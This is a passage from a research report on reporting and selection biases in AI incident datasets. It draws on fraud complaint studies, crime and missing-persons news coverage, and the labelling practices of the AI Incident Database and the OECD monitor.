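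Anderson found that more educated victims complained more often, but age made no statistically significant difference. Latinos complained less than other groups, although the differences by race and ethnicity were not significant overall. The type of fraud mattered far more. Around 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with under 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. A group that mostly suffered debt-relief fraud could therefore produce twenty times as many public complaints as one that mostly bought fraudulent weight-loss products, even if its members were no more likely to complain about any particular type of fraud.

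Anderson's surveys give little support to the common assumption that older victims keep quiet, at least for general fraud. In an AP-NORC poll, about 7 in 10 Americans aged 60 and over said they receive scam attempts daily, compared with 58% of all adults. If older people are common among the recorded victims of AI scams, this higher exposure is a plausible explanation. But surveys can measure only losses that people know about, and none of these included a question about whether the scammer had used AI.

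Complaint counts can be badly misleading about racial differences. Raval (2018), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, matched about 5.2 million consumer complaints to the complainants' postcodes. After adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, he found 25% more complaints per resident in heavily Black areas than in areas with few Black residents, and 22% fewer in heavily Hispanic areas than in areas with few Hispanic residents. From these figures, a reader might wrongly conclude that Black consumers are more willing to complain or suffer slightly more fraud.

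In a companion study, *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), Raval could separate those explanations because he used nine fraud cases in which the authorities had the companies' own customer records. He compared the areas where victims lived with the areas the complaints came from. This gives complaints per victim, an early-stage version of the report-to-incidence ratio (the number of reports from a group divided by the number of harms it suffered). As the Black share of an area's population rises from 0% to 100%, complaints per victim fall by 61%. The same increase in the Hispanic share lowers them by 43%.

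Raval used these results to reweight the national complaint data. Heavily Black areas had only slightly more complaints per resident than areas with few Black residents, but he estimated that their residents were defrauded at more than three times the rate. Under-reporting had hidden most of the difference in harm, and it could do the same in an AI incident dataset.

Raval also tested explanations for the gap. If it existed because victims in minority areas didn't know that they had been cheated, or where to complain, it should close when the losses are large. He compared cases with average losses of $30 to $110 against cases with average losses above $2,000. For Black areas, the gap was wider in the high-loss cases (80%, against 52% in the low-loss cases). For Hispanic areas, it was narrower but still large (47%, against 76%). Distrust of government didn't explain the gap well either, because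 complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus followed a similar pattern. Language didn't explain it well, since the gap for Hispanic areas was smaller where more residents were born abroad. He found limited support for a broader lack of social trust as an explanation. In a long-running national survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents.

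Raval's data describe areas, so they can't show that a Black victim is less likely to complain than a white neighbour. That may be one reason his results look stronger than Anderson's, which come from individuals. Another may be that very few victims in Anderson's data complained to a public body, which would make differences between groups hard to detect.

Raval rejects a lack of information as the explanation for gaps in his fraud cases, but that conclusion probably doesn't carry over to automated decisions. Someone who has lost $2,000 to a business-coaching scheme knows about it and can find out where to complain. A person turned down for a mortgage may lose much more and still have no way to find out that an algorithm treated her unfairly. A lack of information could therefore produce gaps in AI data.

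The size of the loss also strongly affected how often victims complained. Across the nine cases, the rate ranged from 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims, in a fraud that cost each person less than $100, to 144 per 1,000, in one that cost about $2,800. This 400-fold difference is far larger than any gap by race. A group that suffers many small AI harms will therefore hardly appear in complaints compared with one that suffers a few serious ones.

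### Who reports a flooded street

Evidence from outside consumer fraud also suggests that race and housing matter. New York residents can report flooded streets through the city's 311 service, but when nobody in an area reports a flood, officials can't tell whether it stayed dry. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) uses the fact that floods cluster. An area with no reports probably flooded if there were reports of flooding in all the neighbouring areas. The model estimates the chance that each census tract, a small statistical area, flooded, and the chance that a flooded tract produced a report.

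Across three storms between 2021 and 2023, estimated reporting rates for white residents were on average 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. Areas with more homeowners also reported more. The model gives everyone in a tract the same rate, so the estimated racial gaps come entirely from differences in where people live.

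The estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, including that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen. Agostini and colleagues checked the model by using it to predict later reports after Hurricane Ida from those made in roughly the first four hours. A simpler version with one reporting rate for the whole city ranked the tracts just as well, although its probabilities were slightly less accurate. The test is therefore stronger evidence for correcting for under-reporting than for the estimated gaps in reporting between groups.

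A flooded street is also among the easiest harms to report, because anyone can see it, nobody needs to feel ashamed of it, and the city provides a service for reporting it. Reporting still differed by 12% to 24%, so it would be unwise to assume equal reporting of AI harms, which are often harder to see and more embarrassing. But these figures can't be used to correct an AI dataset, and even the direction of the difference could change for harms such as deepfakes.

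### When advocates and courts make harm visible

Harms to disadvantaged people can still get noticed, because some groups have organisations that look for harms to their members, publicise them and help victims sue. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2026 American Civil Liberties Union page that counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to police use of face recognition. An arrest creates an official record, and a lawsuit makes the details available to reporters. The victim of a false match may therefore be easier to find than someone with the same background whom a credit model turned down. The victim may also be easier to find than a poor rural borrower whom the same model penalised for his postcode and whom no organisation represents.

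Who appears in complaint data also depends on where people complain. In Raval's data on complaints per resident, heavily Black areas sent 119% more complaints to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau than areas with few Black residents, compared with 25% more across all channels. Heavily Hispanic areas complained less overall but slightly more to the Bureau. Part of this must reflect what the Bureau covers, because heavily Black areas also had far more complaints about lenders and debt collectors. Political identity may matter as well. A 2017 study by Jung and colleagues, cited by Raval, found higher complaint rates to the Bureau in more liberal communities. A journalist looking for stories about faulty lending algorithms would find a different set of victims in the Bureau's public complaints than elsewhere.

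Advocacy can also influence an AI incident dataset directly. Wei and Heim report that most of the AIID's leading contributors come from civil society, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors who had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. With so few contributors, a handful with a strong interest in one group could noticeably raise that group's count. Their submissions might correct years of neglect or overrepresent a group that the press already covers well, and readers can't tell which from the number of submissions alone.

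## Which victims journalists cover

Complaints, lawsuits and campaigns give journalists far more possible stories than they have time to report, and even serious violence often gets no coverage. *Making the news* (Kaufman, Passman and colleagues, 2020) compared police lists of gunshot victims in three US cities with news reports and found that half of the victims had not made the news. Few AI harms are recorded in anything like a police list, so the best evidence on how journalists choose between victims comes from coverage of shootings, homicides and missing persons.

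### What makes a harm newsworthy

Researchers call the criteria journalists use to choose stories "news values". Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge published the classic list in 1965 in *The Structure of Foreign News*. Their twelve factors include surprise, closeness to the audience's culture, continuity with stories already in the news, and the involvement of elite countries or people. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill updated the list for the British press. Their 2017 version, in *What Is News?*, includes striking pictures or video and "shareability", which is how likely readers are to share a story on social media.

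These criteria don't mention age, gender or race, but most of them favour some identities over others. Prominence is the clearest example, since a fake video of a prime minister is news mainly because of who she is. Closeness favours people who live near an outlet's readers or resemble them. For the international English-language press, these tend to be residents of rich English-speaking countries. Closeness may also favour people who resemble the staff. Lewis Raven Wallace, who has written a book about bias in US journalism, told The Marshall Project that judgements of newsworthiness reflect the lives of editors and reporters, most of whom are white (*When Does Murder Make The News?*, 2020).

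Reporters also want a victim whom readers will sympathise with, ideally one they can name and show in a photograph, with a relative willing to talk. Children attract sympathy and their parents can speak for them, although newspapers often withhold children's names in sexual cases. People with criminal records, debts or insecure immigration status have more to lose from publicity, and readers may blame them for what happened. An editor may think a man who sent his savings to a romance scammer was foolish rather than unlucky.

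Journalists look for novelty, so they tend to cover people who suffer a harm early or in an unusual way. The first schoolgirls whose classmates made fake nudes of them could become international news, while a similar case three years later might get a few lines in a local paper. Groups whose harms are routine, such as pensioners cheated over the telephone, therefore tend to get less coverage. But a running story can keep familiar harms in the news. After lawsuits over teenagers' suicides made chatbots a story about young people, reporters had a reason to look for more teenage victims and less reason to look for middle-aged men in similar trouble.

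News values often conflict. A pensioner who loses money to a cloned voice is sympathetic, but such scams are no longer novel. A senator in a deepfake is prominent but may not be sympathetic. Researchers can't tell from news values alone how much each one raises a victim's chance of coverage. To measure that, they need a full list of victims, including those whom journalists ignored.

### Gunshot victims in three cities

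Kaufman and colleagues used police lists of 1,801 victims of deliberate shootings in Philadelphia, Cincinnati and Rochester, New York, in 2017. They looked for each victim in the Gun Violence Archive, which drew on more than 6,000 media sources, and matched the records by date, location, age and gender. The archive is a news-based incident dataset much like those for AI, so the study is an unusually close parallel to counting AI harms.

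| Victims | Number on police lists | Share in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 158 | 62.7% |
| Men | 1,642 | 48.7% |
| Under 18 | 129 | 57.4% |
| Adults | 1,672 | 49.4% |
| Black | 1,482 | 48.7% |
| Hispanic | 183 | 54.1% |
| White | 111 | 53.2% |
| Died | 289 | 83.4% |
| Survived | 1,500 | 43.3% |

Women who were shot were about 1.3 times as likely as men to make the news, and the gap remained after Kaufman and colleagues adjusted for the city, the victim's age and race, whether the victim died and whether the shooting had several victims. Children were also more likely than adults to make the news, but the difference was smaller and borderline significant. Differences by race were not significant. Whether the victim died and how many people were shot mattered much more than any identity category. The news covered 76% of people shot in incidents with several victims, compared with 43%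 of people shot alone.

Black people made up about 40% of residents in these cities, 83% of the gunshot victims and 81% of the victims in the news. The news therefore gave an almost accurate racial breakdown, and the high number of Black victims reflected a real difference in harm. An analyst who had only the news reports might have suspected journalists of exaggerating that number. The news was much less accurate about severity, since 16% of all the gunshot victims died, compared with 27% of those in the news.

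Each victim was also less likely to make the news on days when their city had more shootings, although the chance that at least one victim would be covered rose. This may help explain why Philadelphia had the lowest rate of coverage, at 46%, and Rochester the highest, at 65%. Philadelphia had 6.8 times as many victims as Rochester but only 4.8 times as many in the news. If reporters who cover AI have similarly limited time, news-based counts will understate the difference between a group that suffers a harm often and one that suffers it occasionally.

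Local television appears to be more selective than the news as a whole. *Systematic disparities in reporting on community firearm violence on local television news* (Beard, Raissian and colleagues, 2024) found that Philadelphia stations over-reported shootings of children, shootings with many victims, and shootings in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and less segregation. A later analysis of the city's television news, *Examining disparities in harmful reporting on community firearm violence*, found that children were more likely than adults to appear in more than one clip, and women were more likely than men to get longer coverage and a follow-up story. People shot in areas with more Black residents were less likely to appear in more than one clip.

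### Homicides

Racial gaps are clearer in studies of homicide. *News media coverage and the epidemiology of homicide* (Sorenson, Peterson Manz and Berk, 1998) compared the 9,442 homicides in Los Angeles County between 1990 and 1994 with 2,782 homicide stories in the Los Angeles Times. In a statistical model that considered characteristics of the victim, suspect and incident together, Black and Hispanic victims and victims without a high school education received less coverage than expected. Women, children, older people and victims in wealthier neighbourhoods received more.

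The result for older people is useful because Kaufman and colleagues divided victims only at age 18. It suggests that journalists do not simply prefer younger victims, at least when the crime is murder. It is much less certain that an older person who loses money to a deepfake gets the same advantage, since fraud is more common than murder and easier to blame on the victim.

Sorenson and colleagues also found more coverage when the suspect was a stranger and less when the suspect was an intimate of the victim. Women are much more likely than men to be killed by a partner, so a newspaper can favour female victims overall and still neglect a typical way women are killed. If the same applies to deepfakes, a woman whose former husband made the images would get less coverage than one targeted by a stranger.

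The sociologists Kailey White, Forrest Stuart and Shannon Morrissey compared police records of Chicago's 762 homicides in 2016 with 2,245 news articles. Two of their three news sources were newspapers' running records of homicides, so even an obscure victim was likely to get at least a brief notice. The study therefore mainly measures how much coverage each victim received. White victims received an average of 3.8 articles, Black victims 2.8 and Hispanic victims 2.6, according to *Stanford researchers find news coverage in Chicago disproportionately devalues Black and Hispanic lives* (Stanford News, 2020).

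Coverage also varied by neighbourhood. Victims in majority-white neighbourhoods received about 450 more words than those in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Articles presented about 35% of victims in majority-white neighbourhoods as people with families, jobs or a place in the community, compared with 17% in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 18% in majority-Hispanic ones. The Marshall Project reports that homicides in mostly white neighbourhoods received the most coverage whatever the victim's race. The gaps persisted when the researchers adjusted for each neighbourhood's homicide rate, so journalists' neglect of places where killings are common doesn't fully explain them.

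The averages by race are sensitive to individual cases, however, because only 4% of the victims, or about 30 people, were white. If one white victim had received 33 articles instead of 3, the white average would have risen by one article, which is the entire gap between white and Black victims. The results for Hispanic people also depend on what the researchers measured. Hispanic victims received slightly fewer articles than Black victims, but victims in majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods received more coverage than those in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

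The three-city study doesn't necessarily contradict the results from Los Angeles and Chicago. Kaufman and colleagues estimated that a Black victim's odds of coverage were 0.8 times those of a white victim, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 1.2, which is consistent with either no gap or a large one. They also recorded only whether a victim appeared anywhere in the news, while the Chicago team measured the amount of coverage. Newspapers could mention Black and white victims about equally often and still write much more about the white victims.

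The largest recent study found that the racial gap in news coverage can change direction with the type of shooting. In *Quantifying racial disparities in media representations of gun violence at scale*, Bagley, Burtner and colleagues (2026) matched 35,991 US articles from 2014 to 2023 to individual shootings and to the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods where they happened. They estimated that a mass shooting gets about ten articles in a majority-white neighbourhood and about four in a neighbourhood where most residents are people of colour, when its other recorded characteristics are the same. They also found that shootings involving police officers get more coverage in neighbourhoods where most residents are people of colour.

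The reversal may have occurred because police violence against Black Americans was a major national issue for much of that decade, so another case fitted a story that readers already knew. Bagley and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause, and they recorded the race of neighbourhoods rather than victims. Their sample also contains only the shootings that received an article of their own, 15,570 of the 375,113 in their source, so it can't show which shootings received no coverage.

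They also found that, among articles that mentioned race, 62% referred only to people of colour and 13% only to white people. These mentions include attackers as well as victims, but if journalists who cover AI incidents do the same, datasets will more often lack a recorded race for white victims. A count by race would then understate their share even if every victim were equally likely to get coverage.

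### Missing persons

The television journalist Gwen Ifill coined the term "missing white woman syndrome" for the idea that journalists prefer to cover young white women. In *Missing White Woman Syndrome*, Sommers (2016) tested this idea by comparing every missing-person story published in 2013 by CNN and by newspapers in Minneapolis, Chicago and Atlanta with the full list of missing people in the FBI's national file.

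Sommers found that missing Black people and missing men were less likely to be covered at all, and received less coverage when they were. Sommers told the US public broadcaster NPR that about half of the articles concerned white women and girls, who make up about a third of the US population (*What We Know (And Don't Know) About 'Missing White Women Syndrome'*, 2017). Their share of articles was therefore about 1.5 times their share of the population. This ratio reflects both whether people were covered and how much, because a woman with twenty articles is counted twenty times.

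The FBI's file classed about 60% of missing people as white and 35% as Black, but it did not separate Latinos from other white people or give figures for race and gender together. Sommers could therefore compare Black people with white people, and men with women, but could not compare the coverage of missing Black women with their actual number. AI researchers would have the same problem if they wanted to know whether adolescent girls are over-reported but could find official figures only by age or by gender, not by both together.

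Sommers adjusted for local median income in his analysis of how much coverage people received, but he had no data on physical attractiveness and little on how each person disappeared. Either could explain part of the gap in coverage. For instance, a reporter might choose a case because the abduction was unusual, and white women might be the victims in more such cases.

A single case can also inflate the number of articles about a small group. In 2013 three women escaped from a house in Cleveland where a man had held them prisoner for about ten years. One was Latina, and the case accounted for about a quarter of that year's articles about missing Latinas. Sommers suspected that the case would have received less attention if all three had been women of colour. A group's coverage can therefore depend partly on who else was harmed in the same incident.

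Coverage can also give a false impression of a trend. After police in Washington, D.C., started publicising cases of missing Black and Latina girls more actively on social media, many people in early 2017 believed that the number of cases had suddenly risen, though it had not.

### Violent deaths and quiet ones

Two people of the same age can have very different chances of news coverage if they die in different ways. *Racial and incident discrepancies in news media reporting* compared news reports of children's deaths in the US state of Georgia with official records for 2014 to 2018. Journalists reported 15 of 59 infant homicides (25%) but only 10 of 524 sudden unexpected infant deaths (1.9%). This 13-fold difference is far larger than any gap by gender, age or race measured in the shooting studies. Journalists rarely covered infant deaths that involved no crime or suspect, even though babies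 are among the most sympathetic victims. Slow AI harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, probably also get little coverage, as Jiao and colleagues expected.

Suicide is especially relevant because the best-known chatbot cases involve it. *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors* used interviews about 155 suicides in three Indian states and found that newspapers had covered 39% of them. They had covered 43% of the women's suicides and 38% of the men's, with widely overlapping margins of error. The study is small, and coverage of ordinary suicides in India may not predict coverage of a suicide that involves an American chatbot. Still, it gives no strong reason to assume that journalists favor women regardless of cause of death or country.

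### How the press covers AI risks

Researchers have studied news about AI mostly by topic rather than by victim. The most detailed study for this purpose, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, found negative effects of AI in 12,385 of them and sorted those effects into seven risk categories. One article could fall into several categories.

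Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 26% of the Israeli articles and 24% of the South African ones, but in 16% of the Indian ones. The share was between 20% and 21% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Victims of discrimination might therefore be more likely to get coverage in Israel than in India. However, the countries may differ in how often AI discriminates, and the sample left out India's press in Hindi and other local languages. The category also combines harms to identifiable groups with exposure to offensive material, so its share does not measure the number of victims.

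Allaham and colleagues compared US news outlets using political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36% of the articles from right-wing outlets and 25% of those from left-wing outlets. The two groups often covered different victims. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested after a false face match when she was eight months pregnant. Right-wing outlets reported that ChatGPT's training might skew its answers against conservatives, and that moderation software flagged negative comments about women more readily than the same comments about men.

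These examples suggest that a dataset's list of harmed parties will depend on which outlets supply its reports, but the researchers did not count how often each group appeared as a victim. Outlets on the left or centre-left published 66% of the US articles in the sample, and those on the right or centre-right published 28%. Right-wing outlets gave discrimination a larger share of their coverage, but because they published fewer articles overall, they ran only about 165 on the subject, compared with about 240 from left-wing outlets. The sample included only articles that were free to read, so the balance in the whole US press could be different.

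In the same study, only 9% of articles covered risks from people's interaction with AI, including overreliance and loss of human relationships. TIME reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that such incidents rose in 2025, including cases of so-called ChatGPT psychosis, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell. Reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, had increased eightfold since 2022.

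Shifts in media attention can change which identities appear in a dataset. Reports of discrimination often identify victims by race or gender, while the chatbot cases that reach the press often involve teenagers or people with mental illness. A fall in discrimination reports could mean that fewer algorithms discriminated, or that editors lost interest in the subject. Greater attention may partly explain the rise in recorded self-harm cases involving chatbots, since Mengesha and colleagues' estimates suggest that these cases grew faster than the harm itself.

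*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), published on the AI Incident Database's own blog, grouped the database's reports by similarity of text. Racism and sexism in search algorithms were the main subject in 2015 and 2016, when robots and self-driving cars also formed prominent groups. Coverage then moved towards wider social effects, such as those of predictive policing, and after 2022 towards chatbots and deepfakes. The analysis did not measure victims' identities, but it suggests that race and gender stood out in early counts because much of the coverage available to the database was about algorithms that treated races and genders differently.

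The OECD sorts 14 themes in its incident monitor by whether their share of coverage is rising, intermittent or declining. A theme's share can fall while the number of stories about it rises. If a monitor collects 1,000 stories in one year, 200 of them about privacy, and 2,000 the next year, 300 of them about privacy, then privacy's share falls from 20% to 15%. A declining share therefore doesn't show that a theme has fewer victims, or even that the news covers fewer of them. The OECD doesn't break down the child safety theme by gender, so a rise in its share could come from fake nudes of girls, blackmail of boys or chatbots that harm both.

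The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) finds that the number of reported incidents is rising but their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable. The OECD's monitor page says the share has fallen. Much of the increase could therefore come from journalists writing more about AI in general. Mengesha and colleagues also warn that the monitor's rising totals combine the effects of media attention, wider deployment and harm per use. If journalists write more about the AI products that teenagers use, the number of young victims in the data could rise even if their risk stayed the same.

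### From crime news to AI news

Some findings about crime news probably apply to AI news with little change. Reporters who cover AI also have limited time, and they are as drawn to deaths, large numbers of victims and sudden events as crime reporters are. The measured preference for women and children seems likely to carry over too, at least when the victim is plainly innocent. Its size may differ, because the three-city study's figures, an advantage of about 1.3-fold for women and 1.2-fold for children, describe shootings on a police list that any local reporter could consult.

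No list of victims exists for most AI harms. AI reporters are more likely to learn of a victim from a lawyer, a campaign group or a post that has spread online, and they can't easily see which victims are missing. Peter Nickeas, who covered violence for the Chicago Tribune, told The Marshall Project that no newspaper could keep up with 800 murders a year, but he at least knew they had happened. Gaps could therefore be larger in AI coverage than in crime coverage, and AI coverage could favour whichever groups have the best advocates.

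A database is more likely to find an incident that has more articles, even though one article is enough to create an entry. If a database has a 10% chance of collecting each article, and the chances are independent, it will find an incident with four articles about 34% of the time and one with ten articles about 65% of the time. Applied to the estimates for mass shootings, this would turn a 2.5-fold gap in articles into a 1.9-fold gap in entries. If the chance per article were 50%, the database would find nearly all the incidents in both groups, and the gap would almost disappear. Editors who search for missed cases in other languages, as Atherton did in early 2026, can reduce such gaps, but only for incidents that some outlet has covered.

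The comparison with crime coverage is least reliable for race. The victim's race is usually incidental in a report of an ordinary murder, and the evidence suggests that Black victims get less attention, but in a story about a discriminatory algorithm, race makes the harm newsworthy. If police arrest a Black man after a false face match, his case fits a well-known story about technology and policing, while a white man's arrest may look like an ordinary mistake. Journalists might therefore over-report Black victims of face recognition and under-report Black victims of voice-cloning scams, where race is not part of the story.

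Bagley and colleagues' result for police shootings is the closest measured parallel, and it supports the idea that an established story can reverse the usual gap in coverage. It isn't evidence about AI. Even if journalists gave extra attention to Black victims of false matches, the higher numbers for those victims could still be real, because face recognition could both fail more often on dark skin and attract more coverage when it does. A count that combines face recognition with scams could also hide both reporting errors, because over-reporting of one would offset under-reporting of the other.

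The same reasoning applies to other identities when they are the subject of the story. Hiring software that rejects an older applicant because of age makes a better story than software that rejects one at random, and a user who accuses a chatbot of bias against conservatives will interest right-wing outlets more than a user with a routine complaint about accuracy. This interest doesn't bring coverage to victims of discrimination that nobody has noticed.

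Crime studies contain almost no evidence on how journalists cover politicians as victims, because few politicians are shot or go missing. Prominence may well affect coverage more than gender or age does, since a fake video of a national leader can make headlines even if it deceives nobody, while one of a private person usually has to have a serious consequence. But politicians are also obvious targets for deepfakes, and a news archive alone can't show how much more often they are targeted than other people.

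## How articles become database entries with an identity attached

After a newspaper covers a harm, the victim counts toward a group's total only if a contributor or a program collects the article and the database entry records the victim's group. Both steps can change a group's share of the recorded incidents, even if journalists cover every group equally.

### Collection by contributors and editors

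By spring 2026 the AIID's 123 named contributors had supplied most of its submissions, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had supplied the other 934. Mengesha and colleagues report that most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about in articles. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find cases in other languages.

Most contributors have submitted a single report, while a handful have submitted hundreds. Richards and colleagues note that the most prolific are current or former AIID editors, and they suspect that police systems stand out in the data partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. For example, seven incidents in the March 2025 data concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. In one of them, a Black man in Chicago spent nearly a year in jail on a murder charge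 that prosecutors later dropped for lack of evidence. If Richards and colleagues are right, the editors' interest in policing raised the number of incidents recorded for the groups that police technology harms most.

An editor then decides whether an article describes a new incident or one already in the database. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a later lawsuit, recall or apology belongs to the original incident. Editors usually create separate entries when sources independently document distinct victims, dates, countries or mechanisms. Victims are therefore more likely to share an entry if journalists describe them as a group rather than individually.

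The guide also affects counts of discrimination. If a source shows only a statistical disparity and no identifiable event, editors file it as an "issue" rather than an incident. A study might find that lenders' algorithms turn down women more often than similar men, but editors would count those women as harmed parties only after someone identified a particular lender and the applicants it had rejected. This rule is reasonable for a database of events, but it leaves out harms that only a comparison of groups can reveal, and identity often matters most in those harms.

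### Collection by software

The program that groups articles for the OECD's monitor, the AIM, runs daily on events that are one to four days old and adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that the program will probably treat later articles as a separate event. To try to catch these repeats, the program compares each new event's summary with the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model checks whether any of them describe the same event.

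The check evidently misses many repeats, which helps explain why Mengesha and colleagues' 77 AIM entries on chatbot-related self-harm contained only three individual cases. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale when they merged the three main datasets. They kept 6,129 incidents from the AIM, which had listed 9,218 a few months earlier. Repeats within the AIM explain only part of the difference, because some of the missing entries duplicated AIID or AIAAIC incidents and others failed the researchers' test of whether an AI system had contributed to harm.

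Splitting affects some groups more than others because some harms stay in the news much longer. Suppose that ten pensioners lose money to voice-cloning scams and ten teenagers come to harm after talking to chatbots. Each scam gets one burst of coverage, while each teenager's case gets three: the first report, a lawsuit some months later and a settlement the following year. If the similarity check links half of the later bursts to the original incidents, the AIM will have ten entries for the pensioners and 20 for the teenagers. Under the AIID's rule, an editor would attach the lawsuits and settlements to the original incidents, so each group would have ten entries.

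A count of AIM entries therefore gives more weight to groups whose cases lead to lawsuits, official inquiries or new laws. The AIID avoids most of this repetition by design, but its coverage depends far more on what a small number of people notice.

### Language and nationality

Richards and colleagues describe the AIID's reports as almost exclusively English, and say that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media cover. The language balance of the AIM is less clear. The OECD refers in one description to more than 150,000 English articles a day from its news supplier, and on another page to 150,000 sources worldwide and more than a million stories a day.

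Even a complete collection of English-language news would distort the count by nationality. For example, newspapers might report 200 AI scams in each of two countries. The first country's papers publish in English, while English-language outlets pick up only 30 of the cases from the second, where papers publish in another language. If contributors find one in ten of the stories available in English, the database will have 20 incidents from the first country and three from the second.

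The 30 cases that are reported in English are unlikely to be typical. Editors have more reason to translate a story about a fake video of a president, or about nude images of schoolgirls, than one about a pensioner's lost savings. Selecting cases by language could therefore change the mix of ages, genders and political roles as well as nationalities. Non-English-speaking countries might seem to have mostly prominent or very young victims because stories about their ordinary victims never appear in English.

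Atherton and McGregor advise editors to search local outlets and regulators' notices, and to use non-English search terms, when they can. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press shows how much this can add, but it also made one small country unusually prominent. Searching only some countries this way improves the record of events but makes nationalities harder to compare, because an analyst has to know which countries editors have searched.

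The AIM tries to balance countries when it describes an event. It picks three articles from different outlets and ranks them by each outlet's standing in its own country, so a leading Kenyan newspaper can rank as high as a leading American one. This ranking affects whose wording the software uses, but it can't add events that the news supplier didn't deliver.

### The Westfield case and the number of reports

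The number of reports attached to an incident can be a misleading measure of press interest, and therefore of which victims interest the press most. For example, the deepfake case at Westfield High School (Incident 597 in the AI Incident Database) has far more reports than similar cases on the database's *Adolescent girls* page.

| School | Students reportedly pictured | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Westfield High School, New Jersey | More than 30 | 57 |
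| Bacchus Marsh Grammar, Australia | 50 | 5 |
| Gladstone Park Secondary College, Australia | Up to 60 | 1 |

The number and ages of the victims can't explain this gap. The girls at Bacchus Marsh were aged nine to 12, younger than most high school students, and there were more of them.

Richards and colleagues' case study suggests that what happened afterwards explains much of this. Each development gave journalists something new to write about. After the school learned of the fake nudes, a parent wrote to other parents urging them to demand a better response. The police investigated but recovered no images, and British newspapers took up the story after the local council acknowledged the incident. A 14-year-old student founded a charity for victims of AI misuse, and she and her mother lobbied politicians in Washington. New Jersey promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced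 a bill against such images.

It also gave contributors something new to submit. Editors had tagged 21 of the Westfield reports as responses to the incident, their label for reactions from schools, police, lawmakers and others. Under the guide, editors should add a report when it contributes important facts, an official document, a formal response or a substantially different perspective. Fifty newspapers that reprinted the same agency story might therefore yield one report, while a slowly developing local dispute might yield a dozen.

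The number of reports attached to an incident also depends on the submitter's effort. A single prolific submitter often supplies many of them and decides when to stop looking, so Richards and colleagues did not treat this number as a key factor in their analysis. A researcher who wants to compare press interest in the Westfield and Gladstone Park cases would do better to search a news archive for both.

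Counting reports instead of incidents can reverse a ranking by nationality. Of 11 deepfake cases at schools on the AIID's page for adolescent girls, five are from Australia, two from the United States, and one each from Guatemala, Chile, Spain and Northern Ireland. But the two American cases have 59 reports in total, while the five Australian cases have nine. American schoolgirls therefore seem to dominate a count by report, and nearly all of their lead comes from the Westfield case.

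The 11 cases illustrate the problem but are too few to show where schoolgirls face the most danger. The problem also affects statistical methods that use repeat reports to estimate how many harms went unrecorded, because a second report may depend on whether a contributor chose to look for one.

### From an article's wording to a label

An entry still needs an identity label before its victim can be counted in a group. For example, a hypothetical article might report that a 72-year-old retired teacher in Ohio lost $18,000 to a caller who imitated her grandson's voice. Readers would learn her age, gender, former job and home state, but the article wouldn't mention her race or politics because neither seems relevant to the story.

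An AIID editor then fills in the harmed party. The guide tells editors to start with the narrowest group that accurately describes the victims, and to add a person's name only if it is useful and appropriate. For a local scam story whose victim is an elderly woman, it suggests the label "elderly scam victims", which records her age but not her gender. The editor also writes a description of about 500 characters, which may or may not mention that she is a woman.

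Finally, a researcher or a language model assigns her to identity categories. The AIID's label is enough to record her age group. The whole article also gives her gender and her job, which might be used to infer her class. The program that Mengesha and colleagues built normally reads only an incident's title, description and named parties. It can also read the first 4,000 characters of the first attached report, but it can still miss details that appear later in that report or only in other reports.

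The AIM uses a language model instead of an editor to list the affected stakeholders. The model works from the three chosen articles when the event enters the monitor, and the label is not currently updated afterwards. This matters when a victim's identity emerges slowly. The first articles about a wrongful arrest might describe only "a Detroit man", while in a lawsuit a year later he might state that he is Black and that the software makes more errors on dark skin. The AIM could then have two entries for the same man, one with his race and one without. An AIID editor should update the original entry, because under the guide editors must revise the labels when they learn more about the victims.

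### Labels that overlap

AIID contributors have traditionally labeled harmed parties in their own words. The editors now encourage shared terms, but many variants remain. The Westfield students appear under "girls", "adolescent girls", "women and girls" and "unnamed female students at Westfield High School", and one of them also appears by name. A program that adds up labels could count the same group five times, while a search only for "high school students" might find a similar case in Issaquah, Washington, and miss Westfield.

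Labels for the boys who made the images, such as "boys" and "adolescent boys", appear in a separate field for people who used the AI system. An analyst who searches whole entries for these words could mistake perpetrators for victims.

Editors sometimes merge labels that mean the same thing. Atherton and McGregor warn that this can change the totals without any new incident, so an analyst should record the date of the data. Apparent growth in harm to a group of people could reflect changes in labelling, especially as the editors apply the current rules mainly to new entries and correct older ones only gradually. The AI Incident Database has tried software that groups similar names automatically, but people still had to spend a lot of time labelling the results.

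### Identities that nobody mentions

Journalists tend to mention an identity when it seems unusual or relevant, and leave out whatever they expect readers to assume. A story about a pensioner usually mentions her age prominently, while a story about a 40-year-old may call him "a local man". Bagley and colleagues found that articles on gun violence mention race mostly for people of colour, which fits this pattern.

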